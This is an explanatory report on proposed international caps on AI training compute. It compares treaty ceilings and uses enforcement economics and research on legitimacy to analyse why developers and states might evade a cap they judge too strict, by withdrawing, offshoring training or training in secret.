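# When a cap on AI training compute is judged too strict: withdrawal, offshoring and hidden training

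## What is a training-compute cap, and who calls the proposed ones too strict?

A training-compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several research groups have proposed that states adopt such a cap by treaty, because they fear that developers will otherwise build systems nobody can control. No international cap was in force in early December 2026. Evidence about how states and developers would behave under a cap they thought unjustified therefore comes mostly from economic models, earlier limits on other technologies, and partial tests such as the controls on AI chip exports.

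Training compute is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until it performs well, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. A training run is one such process, and its size is the total FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. One Nvidia H100, a processor commonly used as a reference for comparing AI chips, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, so sixteen of them working for a week perform roughly 10^22.

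### How a cap works

Most proposals ban training runs above a compute ceiling, allow runs in a band below it with a licence or under monitoring, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and starts the monitored band at 10^22.

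A developer would have to report a run inside that band before starting it, and give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and access to the training code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

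The definition of a training run matters because a developer could otherwise stop just under the ceiling and continue training under another name. Scher and colleagues count later tuning of a finished model as training. They set a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further tuning of models that already exist when the treaty begins, since developers have published many of those models and nobody can recall them.

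FLOP is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, while a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance.

A cap does not stop AI capability from improving. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of fixed size would achieve after two years what takes nine times as much computation today, and after five years what takes more than two hundred times as much. Progress also comes in jumps. On one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is about two years of progress at the usual rate. The MIRI draft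 therefore restricts research into training methods as well as training itself. It also allows the cap to change. The head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, approved it.

### The proposed levels

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a numerical cap on training compute. MIRI's is the lowest. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Anthony Aguirre (2025) both propose 10^27 FLOP, with licences required from 10^25. For scale, the table below shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each cap at full rated speed, which real clusters do not reach. It also shows what would have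 happened under each cap to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its training.

| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Start of the supervised band (FLOP) | Time to the ceiling on 10,000 H100s | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, monitoring | 28 hours | Forbidden |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None specified | 12 days | Allowed |
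| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | 3.2 years | Allowed, below the band |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | 3.2 years | Allowed, below the band |

So one proposal would have banned DeepSeek-R1, while two others would not have required its developer to get a license on the basis of training size. DeepSeek-R1's training size is not unusual. Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the related DeepSeek-V3 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. These figures are rough because developers publish little about their training and only some models have confident estimates.

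The highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a 10^24 run will deliver in a little over six years what a 10^27 run delivers today. A fixed cap therefore loosens quickly. Scher and colleagues compared their ceiling with the state of the art in August 2025. If the trend has held since, a 10^24 run in December 2026 would match an August 2025 run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

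A plan can also be stricter than its headline ceiling suggests if it limits processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set that limit at 10^19 FLOP a second, and Aguirre sets it at 10^20. A cluster running at 10^19 would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so if the limit covers training hardware, the plan of Miotti and colleagues is much stricter than its ceiling alone. Proponents have not settled on their numbers either. Miotti earlier worked on a draft treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI now proposes.

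### What "too strict" can mean

People who call a cap too strict may be making different complaints. One is that the cap sits below the point where training becomes dangerous, so the treaty forbids harmless training. This is a factual claim about AI that nobody can settle at present. Scher and colleagues say they set their cap below that point on purpose. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and they want a margin. But the danger point falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a cap that is ten times too low when states sign it will lose its entire margin in about two years, and could be too lax by an early review conference.

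A separate complaint is that a cap's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. A cap set below the danger point may still be worth having as a precaution, while one set exactly at that point may not be if enforcing it does enough damage. Judging this means comparing the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss, with all the cap's drawbacks, including any new risks it creates. Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks themselves: useful AI forgone, an opening for authoritarian abuse, the surrender of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and losses to industry and financial markets. They accept these because the catastrophe they want to prevent is human extinction, where even a small change in probability outweighs a great deal. Critics who think the probability is negligible can make the same calculation and reach the opposite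 conclusion.

Finally, the states and developers that a cap is meant to bind may mistakenly believe that it is too low or gives up too much. Suppose that training becomes dangerous just above 10^24 FLOP and that a cap there does far more good than harm. A government whose advisers think all training below 10^27 FLOP is safe will still believe that the treaty denies it a thousandfold range of safe, useful training, and it will act on that belief. Even if the facts about danger and drawbacks justify a cap, compliance depends in large part on what states and developers believe about those facts.

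### The case for a low cap, and the case against

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous model, so it is safer to set the ceiling too low than too high. Setting it too low would mean losing some useful AI, while setting it too high could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. They point out that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they do not expect developers to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) before someone builds superintelligence. They also want the limit to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to police the model's use as well as training, which requires much more invasive controls. They offer their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

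In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against proposals to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. She argued that alignment improves when researchers try ideas on real systems and fix what goes wrong, and that a pause would confine them to models they could already align fairly well. She also expected chips to keep improving during a pause, because most proposals did not restrict hardware research. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, it would be sixteen times higher after a decade. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, and capabilities might jump faster than anyone could test them.

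She predicted evasion because she expected governments to adopt a different pause from the one its advocates would design, and to leave some countries out. Illegal labs would spring up inside the pausing countries, train remotely on hardware abroad to avoid detection, and take less care over safety than the legal labs. The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for labs in countries with looser rules, and many could do so remotely. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment to get ahead while they could. As they caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift the pause in a hurry, which would be dangerous for the reason she gave about hardware.

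These were forecasts, and Belrose expected some of them to prove wrong. They also describe a partial pause, and MIRI largely agrees with her about partial pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would hold only until the next competitor arrived, probably in a couple of years. Their draft treaty is therefore meant to include every country, and it tracks chips and restricts research. This addresses several of the defects Belrose listed but requires a far more intrusive regime. Belrose doubted that governments would agree to a truly global pause, and thought that the power needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some authoritarian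 risk, but judge it smaller than the risk on the present course, where a handful of people might end up in control of superintelligence.

The two sides still disagree mainly about whether alignment research can progress without stronger models to study. MIRI would keep the cap until the field had a years-long record of success. If Belrose is right, the cap would prevent researchers from building that record, and the extra time would be of little use. Neither side has decisive evidence. Her premise that researchers could study nothing stronger than GPT-4 is out of date, since a cap agreed now would still let them study much stronger existing models.

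Some later critics object to using a treaty at all, whatever cap it sets. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Free Beacon, noted that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into being, and attributed most of the restraint that did occur to American power. Scher and colleagues cite much the same record but conclude that an AI treaty needs stronger obligations.

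### What American and Chinese officials say

The officials who spoke about limits in the autumn of 2026 disputed whether to have them at all and whether the other side would respect them, but hardly discussed how many FLOP to allow. They were responding to a September essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who called for a slowdown on safety grounds and for cooperation with China, while also urging Washington to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. The Associated Press reported the replies in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump and formerly his "AI czar", said that China had already rejected slowing down. He said of a Chinese commitment on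 AI that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", whereas compliance could be checked in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union.

The research does not support Sacks's unqualified version of this objection. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden facilities become much harder to detect as they shrink. If they are right, Sacks's objection is stronger against a low cap than a high one, because breaking a low cap takes fewer chips.

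Sacks had objections besides verification. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he wanted the industry disciplined by product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than by an approval regime. In June he had warned, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that the United States could lose the race if it regulated AI the way it regulates medicines, because its lead was only six to nine months. A licensing band is an approval regime, so on this reasoning Sacks would object to the 10^25 licensing threshold of Miotti and colleagues even if no developer came near their ceiling.

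The president has been blunter. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, and would not allow it. He acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that called for careful management (A News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In late September, he and the heads of leading technology companies had signed a voluntary 308-word pact that calls for the leading developers to follow safety procedures and have internal teams oversee the work (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

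Chinese statements are warmer towards international governance but stop well short of endorsing a cap. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Before the September meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

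The US and Chinese governments have made agreements on communication about AI and on its role in military decisions, but none that limits the size of a training run. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quoted both official texts, which match closely except that Washington wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". In November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (TechRadar) noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

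The cap that MIRI proposes would need both governments at its centre to join, and one of them currently rejects international regulation of AI in principle. Even if both signed, under public pressure or after an accident, some officials and many companies would probably still think the limit unjustified. They would have three ways to escape it. The first is for a state to stay out as a non-party, or to join and later withdraw, though Scher and colleagues would deny non-parties access to AI chips. The second is offshoring, in which a developer moves its training, or the people and money behind it, to a non-party's territory. The third is concealed training, in which a developer stays where it is and secretly trains a model above the cap, with or without its government's knowledge.

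## Why might developers obey a tighter limit less?

A developer that thinks a cap is too strict may still comply if breaking it would leave the developer worse off. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mainly among polluters and employers, and some of their models predict that tightening a rule can reduce compliance. Nobody has tested these models on a training-compute cap. They also assume that firms comply only when doing so leaves them better off, which leaves out developers who would comply because they think the cap is justified.

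### The Viscusi and Zeckhauser model

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of this literature, traces the basic approach to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 model of crime treats a fine like any other cost of doing business. If inspectors check a firm with probability a and fine it D dollars for breaking the rule, the expected penalty is a × D. A firm complies only if its cost of compliance, c, is no greater than a × D. Firms with low compliance costs therefore comply, and the rest risk the fine. More inspections or larger fines bring more firms into compliance.

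In *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979), W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser asked how strict a standard should be when a government cannot make everyone comply. A tighter standard raises each firm's cost of complying but does not change the expected penalty. Firms that still comply behave better than before, but those whose cost now exceeds the expected penalty stop complying and may drop precautions they took under the looser standard.

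Suppose N firms comply with a standard that requires an amount of restraint s from each. If the other firms show no restraint, the total is N × s. Tightening the standard slightly adds a little restraint from each firm that still complies, but the total falls by s for every firm that drops out. Beyond some point, tightening reduces total restraint. Under full compliance no firm drops out, so the government can keep tightening until the extra benefit no longer justifies the cost to firms. The best standard is therefore looser when enforcement is incomplete.

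*Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) reports that Viscusi and Zeckhauser recommended this for most circumstances. Their model uses a lump-sum penalty, which is the same however badly a firm breaks the rule.

### Ten developers and three kinds of penalty

Suppose ten developers each want a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Each tenfold reduction in the size of the run would cost the first developer $1 billion, the second $2 billion, and so on up to $10 billion for the tenth. A developer that breaks the cap faces an expected penalty of $12 billion, however large the breach, for example because it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $24 billion.

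If the cap is 10^26, all ten developers comply, because even developer 10 loses only 10 billion. A cap of 10^25 doubles each developer's loss from complying. Developer 6 would lose 12 billion and barely finds it worthwhile to comply, while developers 7 to 10 do better by risking a violation. At 10^24 only four comply, so the strictest cap leaves six developers training at 10^27, compared with none under the loosest.

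How much harm this does depends on how one measures restraint. If each tenfold cut in a developer's training compute counts as one step, the ten developers together cut 10 steps under the 10^26 cap, 12 under the 10^25 cap and 12 under the 10^24 cap. Full compliance would give 10, 20 and 30. On this measure, tightening the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 gains nothing. A government that cared only about the largest run would choose 10^26, the only cap of the three that all ten developers obey. The danger from AI may depend mostly on a few of the largest models, unlike pollution, which usually adds up across firms.

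Developers that break the cap also exceed it by as much as they like. Developer 7 would lose 14 billion by complying with the 10^25 cap. Training at 10^26 would cost it 19 billion, made up of 7 billion in lost capability and the 12 billion expected penalty, while training at 10^27 would cost it only the penalty. Economists call the general principle marginal deterrence. According to Heyes, the overall level of the penalty affects whether a firm breaks the rule, but how far it then goes depends only on how much the penalty rises with the size of the violation. A flat penalty does not rise, so it gives a firm that breaks the rule no reason to limit the violation.

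Jones, replying to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, showed that their advice depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the violation. In the example, suppose the expected penalty is 12 billion dollars for each tenfold step above the cap. No developer saves more than 10 billion by taking a step, so all ten comply at every level. If the penalty were 6 billion a step, developers 1 to 6 would comply and the other four would train at 10^27 under all three caps. When costs and penalties both grow in proportion to the number of steps, tightening the cap does not make anyone stop complying.

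Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies, found that many of them make the expected penalty vary, and concluded that the policies in recent environmental laws called for stricter standards to make up for weak enforcement. This can work when the penalty rises ever more steeply. Suppose the expected penalty is 3 billion dollars for the first step above the cap, a further 9 billion for the second and a further 15 billion for the third. Each developer keeps adding compute until the added penalty for the next step would exceed its gain from that step.

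| Cap (FLOP) | Flat penalty, 12 billion | 12 billion for each step | 3, then 9, then 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 comply | 10 comply | 3 comply, 7 train at 10^27 |
| 10^25 | 6 comply, 4 train at 10^27 | 10 comply | 3 comply, 6 train at 10^26, 1 at 10^27 |
| 10^24 | 4 comply, 6 train at 10^27 | 10 comply | 3 comply, 6 train at 10^25, 1 at 10^26 |

With the rising penalty, only three developers ever comply. Yet tightening the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 makes nine of the ten runs smaller, and tightening it to 10^24 makes all ten smaller. A government that wants nobody to train above 10^26 can achieve this by setting the cap at 10^24 and tolerating the breaches, so a low compliance rate does not by itself show that a cap has failed. *Optimal Environmental Standards under Asymmetric Information and Imperfect Enforcement* similarly finds that, even when fines rise with the size of the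 breach, the best policy can leave some firms in violation, depending on monitoring costs and how much the regulator knows about the firms.

If a government sets a cap lower than it really wants, the developers that obey it are restricted more than necessary. In the example, they are held to a hundredth of the size that the government would accept. The authorities must also find out how large an illegal run was so that they can scale the penalty to it.

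### When developers can fight the penalty

Even when fines grow with the size of the breach, a tighter limit can worsen firms' conduct if they can spend money to reduce the fines. Heyes describes a model by Kambhu in which a firm's fine is proportional to the gap between the standard and its actual conduct, but the firm can hire lawyers to lower the share it pays. If legal spending were fixed, tightening the standard would not change the conduct of a firm already in breach, because the fine for each further unit of violation would stay the same. But a tighter standard widens the gap and raises the total fine, so the firm gains more from hiring lawyers and spends more on them. It then pays a smaller share of the fine for each unit of violation and has less reason to restrain itself. In Kambhu's model, tightening always makes non-compliant firms behave worse. Heyes attributes that certainty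 to the model's particular assumptions, but accepts that tightening could have this effect in practice.

In the ten-developer example, suppose that spending 2 billion dollars on lawyers would cut the expected penalty from 12 billion to 9 billion a step. Developer 10 would still obey a cap of 10^26, since complying would cost 10 billion and breaking the cap would cost 11 billion, including the lawyers. At 10^25 either choice would cost 20 billion. At 10^24 complying would cost 30 billion and breaking the cap 29 billion, so it would break the cap. Spending on lobbying or concealment could have the same effect.

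Heyes has also modelled firms that make themselves harder to inspect. A factory might build clean areas for inspectors to sample, or buy the land around it so that remote sensors have to work from farther away. In this model, more frequent inspections or harsher penalties can push firms towards opaque methods and worsen their conduct, while more thorough inspections push them towards transparent methods. He concludes that regulators should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard theory recommends, particularly where firms can easily hide what they do.

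Another way to improve compliance is to make the legal option more attractive. Nowell and Shogren, whose work Heyes also summarises, modelled firms that can dump waste legally for a fee or illegally at the risk of a fine. In their model, lowering the fee always reduced illegal dumping, while raising the fine could increase it, because firms spent more on contesting enforcement. The exemptions for medical and other safe work in MIRI's draft treaty would work similarly, by letting a developer pursue some of what it wants without breaking the cap.

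### Evidence from real rules

In the early 1980s, the expected penalty for breaking American workplace safety rules was far below the cost of complying, which is the main condition of the Viscusi and Zeckhauser model. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces those rules, imposed penalties averaging $57 per violation and totaling about $6 million a year. The rules OSHA had proposed between 1975 and 1980 would cost industry between $100 billion and $500 billion. At the inspection rates of the time, an enterprise could expect a visit less than once every 200 years. Inspectors found fewer than two violations per visit, so the average enterprise's expected fine was under a dollar a year.

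Viscusi also observed that inspectors reduced the fines of employers who then fixed the problem, so an employer could wait for an inspection before fixing anything. A cap that only required a developer to stop an illegal run once inspectors found it would have the same weakness. However, Viscusi's figures describe incentives and do not show how many firms would have complied with looser rules. Employers also had reasons for safety that had little to do with OSHA, including 69 billion dollars in extra wages for risky jobs and more than 10 billion in insurance premiums for injured workers.

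Air pollution data fit the flat-penalty prediction less well. Heyes cites a White House study which found that 65 per cent of industrial sources had broken their limits, but were in breach only 11 per cent of the time and exceeded the limits by about 10 per cent. Many firms cheated a little, whereas the ten-developer example with a flat penalty suggests that a few would cheat a lot. Official compliance figures can also mislead, because agencies generally class a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. A 1979 government audit estimated that only 3 per cent of the sources classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

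The closest thing to a direct test comes from the minimum wage. *Understanding “Wage Theft”* (Clemens and Strain, 2022) examines what employers did when American states raised their minimum wages between 2011 and 2019. Some states raised theirs by more than $4 an hour, while many kept the federal minimum of $7.25. Clemens and Strain used wages that workers reported in a national survey to measure how much underpayment rose when a state's minimum went up. They tried to exclude legal exceptions, such as the lower minimum for tipped workers.

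Clemens and Strain found that, among workers aged 16 to 25, a one-dollar rise in the minimum wage increased average wages by 29 cents and underpayment by 3.6 cents. Across their estimates, the increase in underpayment was 12 to 17 per cent of the wage gain. So a tighter rule did produce more violations, as the model predicts, but the violations cancelled only a small part of the benefit. Clemens and Strain describe compliance as the norm.

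In the study's comparisons between states, underpayment rose much more after newly legislated minimum wage increases than after increases that followed automatically from inflation under older laws. Employers could see the automatic increases coming and adjust their staffing and benefits in advance. Compliance recovered by the end of the period in states that had legislated moderate increases, but not in states that had legislated large ones. The study also cites research on ten European countries and on eleven developing countries, which found that underpayment was most common where the minimum wage was high relative to average pay.

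The increase in underpayment was also largest in states with strong enforcement. Clemens and Strain suggest this is because strong enforcement relies partly on workers reporting their employers. A worker reports underpayment when it brings a raise, but may keep quiet if the legal wage is so high that the employer would rather cut the job. An AI regulator that relied on employees to report illegal training runs could have the same problem if a strict cap threatened their jobs or seemed pointless to them.

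These results are somewhat uncertain because workers sometimes misreport their wages. Clemens and Strain had to assume that such errors did not change systematically when the minimum wage rose, though they ran several checks that support this. The amount at stake also differs between a minimum wage and a compute cap. An employer who underpays a young worker saves a few dollars an hour, while a developer might see an illegal run as worth billions.

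### How well the model fits AI developers

Most enforcement models assume many firms and few inspectors. Frontier AI has few developers, so a government could inspect all of them, perhaps continuously. Detection would then be far more likely than under OSHA, and a moderate fine could deter violations. But this advantage shrinks as the cap falls. About 130 H100s running at full rated speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so many more organisations could break a low cap, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

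Losing any one developer also matters more when there are few of them. A safety rule remains mostly effective if one workshop among thousands ignores it, but one developer in ten that trains at 10^27 under a 10^24 cap may produce the kind of system the cap was supposed to prevent.

The gain from breaking the limit may also be too large for any fine to match. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, and economists call a firm "judgement-proof" once its liabilities exceed its wealth. If a developer is worth 60 billion dollars and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected fine cannot exceed 6 billion. Heyes adds that law and politics often keep fines below this maximum, partly because severe but rarely used penalties look capricious. Firms can also reduce what they stand to lose by putting risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Heyes cites evidence that large American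 corporations do this with their environmentally riskiest activities, and a developer could do the same with an illegal training run.

A limit on fines brings back the problem that Viscusi and Zeckhauser identified, even if the penalty is meant to rise with the size of the breach. Suppose the expected penalty is again 12 billion dollars for each step but cannot exceed 24 billion in total. All ten developers still obey caps of 10^26 and 10^25. At 10^24, complying costs developer 9 27 billion and developer 10 30 billion, so both break the cap. Since they already face the maximum penalty, a larger breach adds nothing to it, and they train at 10^27. A penalty that rises with each step therefore deters developers only as long as they can pay the fine for the last step.

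In Immordino and Pagano's model (*Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, 2003), a firm complies only if complying costs no more than the maximum penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. The required probability is therefore the cost of complying divided by the maximum penalty. If developer 10 could pay at most 40 billion dollars, the authorities would need a 25 per cent chance of catching it to enforce a cap of 10^26, 50 per cent for 10^25 and 75 per cent for 10^24. A cap of 10^23 would require certain detection, and no amount of inspection could enforce a stricter one. Immordino and Pagano also assume that each increase in the probability of detection costs more than the last, so the cost of enforcement rises faster than the strictness of the rule.

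Researchers conclude that richer countries with honest officials can sustain stricter standards, and they find that environmental standards tend to be stricter in countries with higher incomes and less corruption. This pattern does not show whether firms obey the standards. If the same reasoning holds for AI, one worldwide cap would be much harder to enforce in some countries than in others. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* argues that a government that cannot change the penalty can adjust the standard to similar effect.

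Criminal liability for executives and engineers would get around the limit on fines, because a bankrupt company's managers can still go to prison. It would also reach the people who decide whether to start a run. Immordino and Pagano say that adding imprisonment would not change their main result, that a stricter standard needs more enforcement. Marginal deterrence also applies to prison sentences, since an executive who faces the same sentence for a run of 10^25 FLOP as for one of 10^27 has no legal reason to stop at 10^25. Individuals may also respond differently from companies. A founder who owns much of the company could gain a lot from an illegal run, while a salaried engineer would gain little and might refuse to take part. Prosecution would also require a willing government, and one that secretly approved of the run would not prosecute.

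Developers could also leave the regulated activity altogether. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) points out that a regulation, unlike criminal law, binds only those who take part in the activity it covers. It models firms that can comply, cheat or stay out, under regulators who also reward a good record, and finds that the harshest possible sanction may not be the best. Leaving serves a cap's purpose if the developer gives up frontier training, but not if it takes its staff and money to a country outside the agreement.

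AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, so cheating by one can make complying more expensive for the others. The standard models also leave this out, treating each firm's cost of complying as independent of what other firms do. Suppose that in the original example, with the flat penalty of 12 billion dollars, every developer that breaks the cap adds 1 billion to the cost of complying for each of the others. A cap of 10^26 still holds, because nobody has a reason to cheat first. Under a cap of 10^25, developers 7 to 10 cheat as before, which makes complying too expensive for developers 5 and 6. Once they cheat, developer 4 does too, and then developer 3. Only two of the ten still comply, compared with six without this effect, and under a cap of 10^24 only one does.

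Competition could also make a cap easier to accept. Much of what a developer loses by training a smaller model is its position relative to its rivals, and it loses less of that if they are held to the same limit. A developer that trusts inspectors to catch rivals who cheat may therefore find even a low cap tolerable. If it expects them to get away with cheating, it may cheat too, to avoid losing customers and staff to them, even if it would have preferred that everyone complied.

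## Does it matter whether people think the limit is justified?

In economic models of enforcement, compliance depends on what it costs and on the penalty for breaking the rule. Psychologists and lawyers have long argued that people also obey a rule because they think it is right or because they accept the authority that made it. If so, people would comply less with a cap they thought unjustified, even if the penalties stayed the same. Doubts about the cap would probably weaken the penalties too, because enforcing them depends on employees, inspectors, prosecutors and legislators.

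### Why people obey the law

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied this question in Chicago and published the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 interviewers telephoned 1,575 people and asked what they thought of the police and courts, what dealings they had had with them in the past year, and how well they obeyed the law. Interviewers questioned a random subset of 804 again a year later, so Tyler could check whether people whose attitudes had changed also behaved differently.

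In a later article, *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler explained that he had compared three influences on compliance: the perceived risk of punishment, belief in the legitimacy of the authorities, and belief that the law matched one's own sense of right and wrong. Both legitimacy and morality influenced compliance. People's views of legitimacy depended heavily on procedure. They cared less about winning a dispute than about having neutral, honest officials who let them make their case and treated them with respect.

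Legitimacy and morality can lead people to opposite decisions about obeying a law. During the Vietnam War, some people who doubted that the war was wise fought in it because they accepted the government's authority, while others thought it immoral and broke the law. An engineer who thinks a cap of 10^24 FLOP is far too low might still comply if she trusts the treaty's technical body and expects it to listen to evidence. But if she also thinks the body serves its most powerful members, only the penalty would restrain her. Tyler noted that many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking laws. Developers might come to see a harmless training run above the cap the same way.

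Later studies find a modest association between legitimacy and compliance. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined the results of 64 studies. Across 55 samples containing 72,237 people, the correlation between legitimacy beliefs and compliance was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population complied and half regarded the authorities as legitimate, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57 per cent of those who regarded the authorities as legitimate complied, against 43 per cent of the rest. The correlation varied widely between samples. In a survey covering many European countries, it was about zero in Bulgaria and Ukraine and 0.17 in Ireland and Spain.

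Most of these studies measured beliefs and behaviour at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Breaking the law may lower people's opinion of the police, or a rebellious temperament may cause both. In seven samples that were followed over time, the correlation was higher, at 0.225, or 0.19 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. This makes it less likely that the correlation arises only because offending lowers people's opinion of the police, but temperament could still explain it. Walters suspects that the legitimacy questionnaires partly measure a lasting hostility to authority, which a better rule might do little to change.

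The experimental evidence is mixed. Walters and Bolger cite a review of programmes in which police officers set out to treat people more fairly. Compliance and cooperation improved, but belief in the legitimacy of the police did not, so fair treatment may have worked in some other way. All this research concerns individuals such as students, drivers and prisoners, so it may not apply to companies with billions of dollars at stake.

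### Companies and unreasonable rules

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan make the best-known argument about companies in *Going by the Book* (1982). A general rule never fits every workplace, so an inspector who applies it literally will sometimes order expensive changes that make nobody safer. Managers who were willing to cooperate then conclude that the inspector does not care about safety. They stop volunteering information, do only what the rules require, and contest every citation. The inspector then has to rely on formal powers, which confirms the managers' low opinion of the inspector.

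A FLOP ceiling can seem unjustified because it ignores what a model is for. The exemptions in MIRI's draft for medical and other safe work would help if the technical body granted them readily. If it refused most requests or took a year to decide each one, developers might conclude that its real purpose was to stop them working.

Bardach and Kagan's argument assumes that most companies start out willing to comply. *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism* (Coglianese, 2024) describes this as the prevailing assumption among American regulators for decades. On this view, most businesses will comply as long as somebody punishes the few bad ones, because nobody wants to be the "sucker" who follows the rules while others ignore them. The idea goes back to Chester Bowles, who ran federal price controls during the Second World War. People usually quote him as saying that 5 per cent of businesses are bad, but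 Coglianese found that he put the figure at 2 to 3 per cent and had no systematic research to support it.

One study in Walters and Bolger's collection, which followed 359 Australian tax offenders, gives indirect support to Bardach and Kagan's argument. Offenders who saw the tax office as more legitimate complied better (a correlation of 0.22), and those who thought it had treated them fairly were much more likely to see it as legitimate (0.57). But the study does not show that harsh treatment turned willing taxpayers into resisters, and it looked at individuals rather than companies with lawyers and shareholders.

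### Franck on legitimacy between states

No world police force makes states keep their agreements, yet the international lawyer Thomas Franck observed that nearly all states obey most international rules nearly all of the time. In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), Franck argued that states are more likely to comply voluntarily with a rule when they believe it was made and is applied through a proper process. According to Thomas (2013), the book prompted a surge of scholarship on legitimacy and international law.

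Franck identified four properties that make a rule seem legitimate. Determinacy means the text makes clear what it requires. Symbolic validation means ceremony or pedigree marks the rule as authoritative. Coherence means the rule treats like cases alike and rests on principles found in other rules. Adherence means states made the rule under accepted higher rules for making law.

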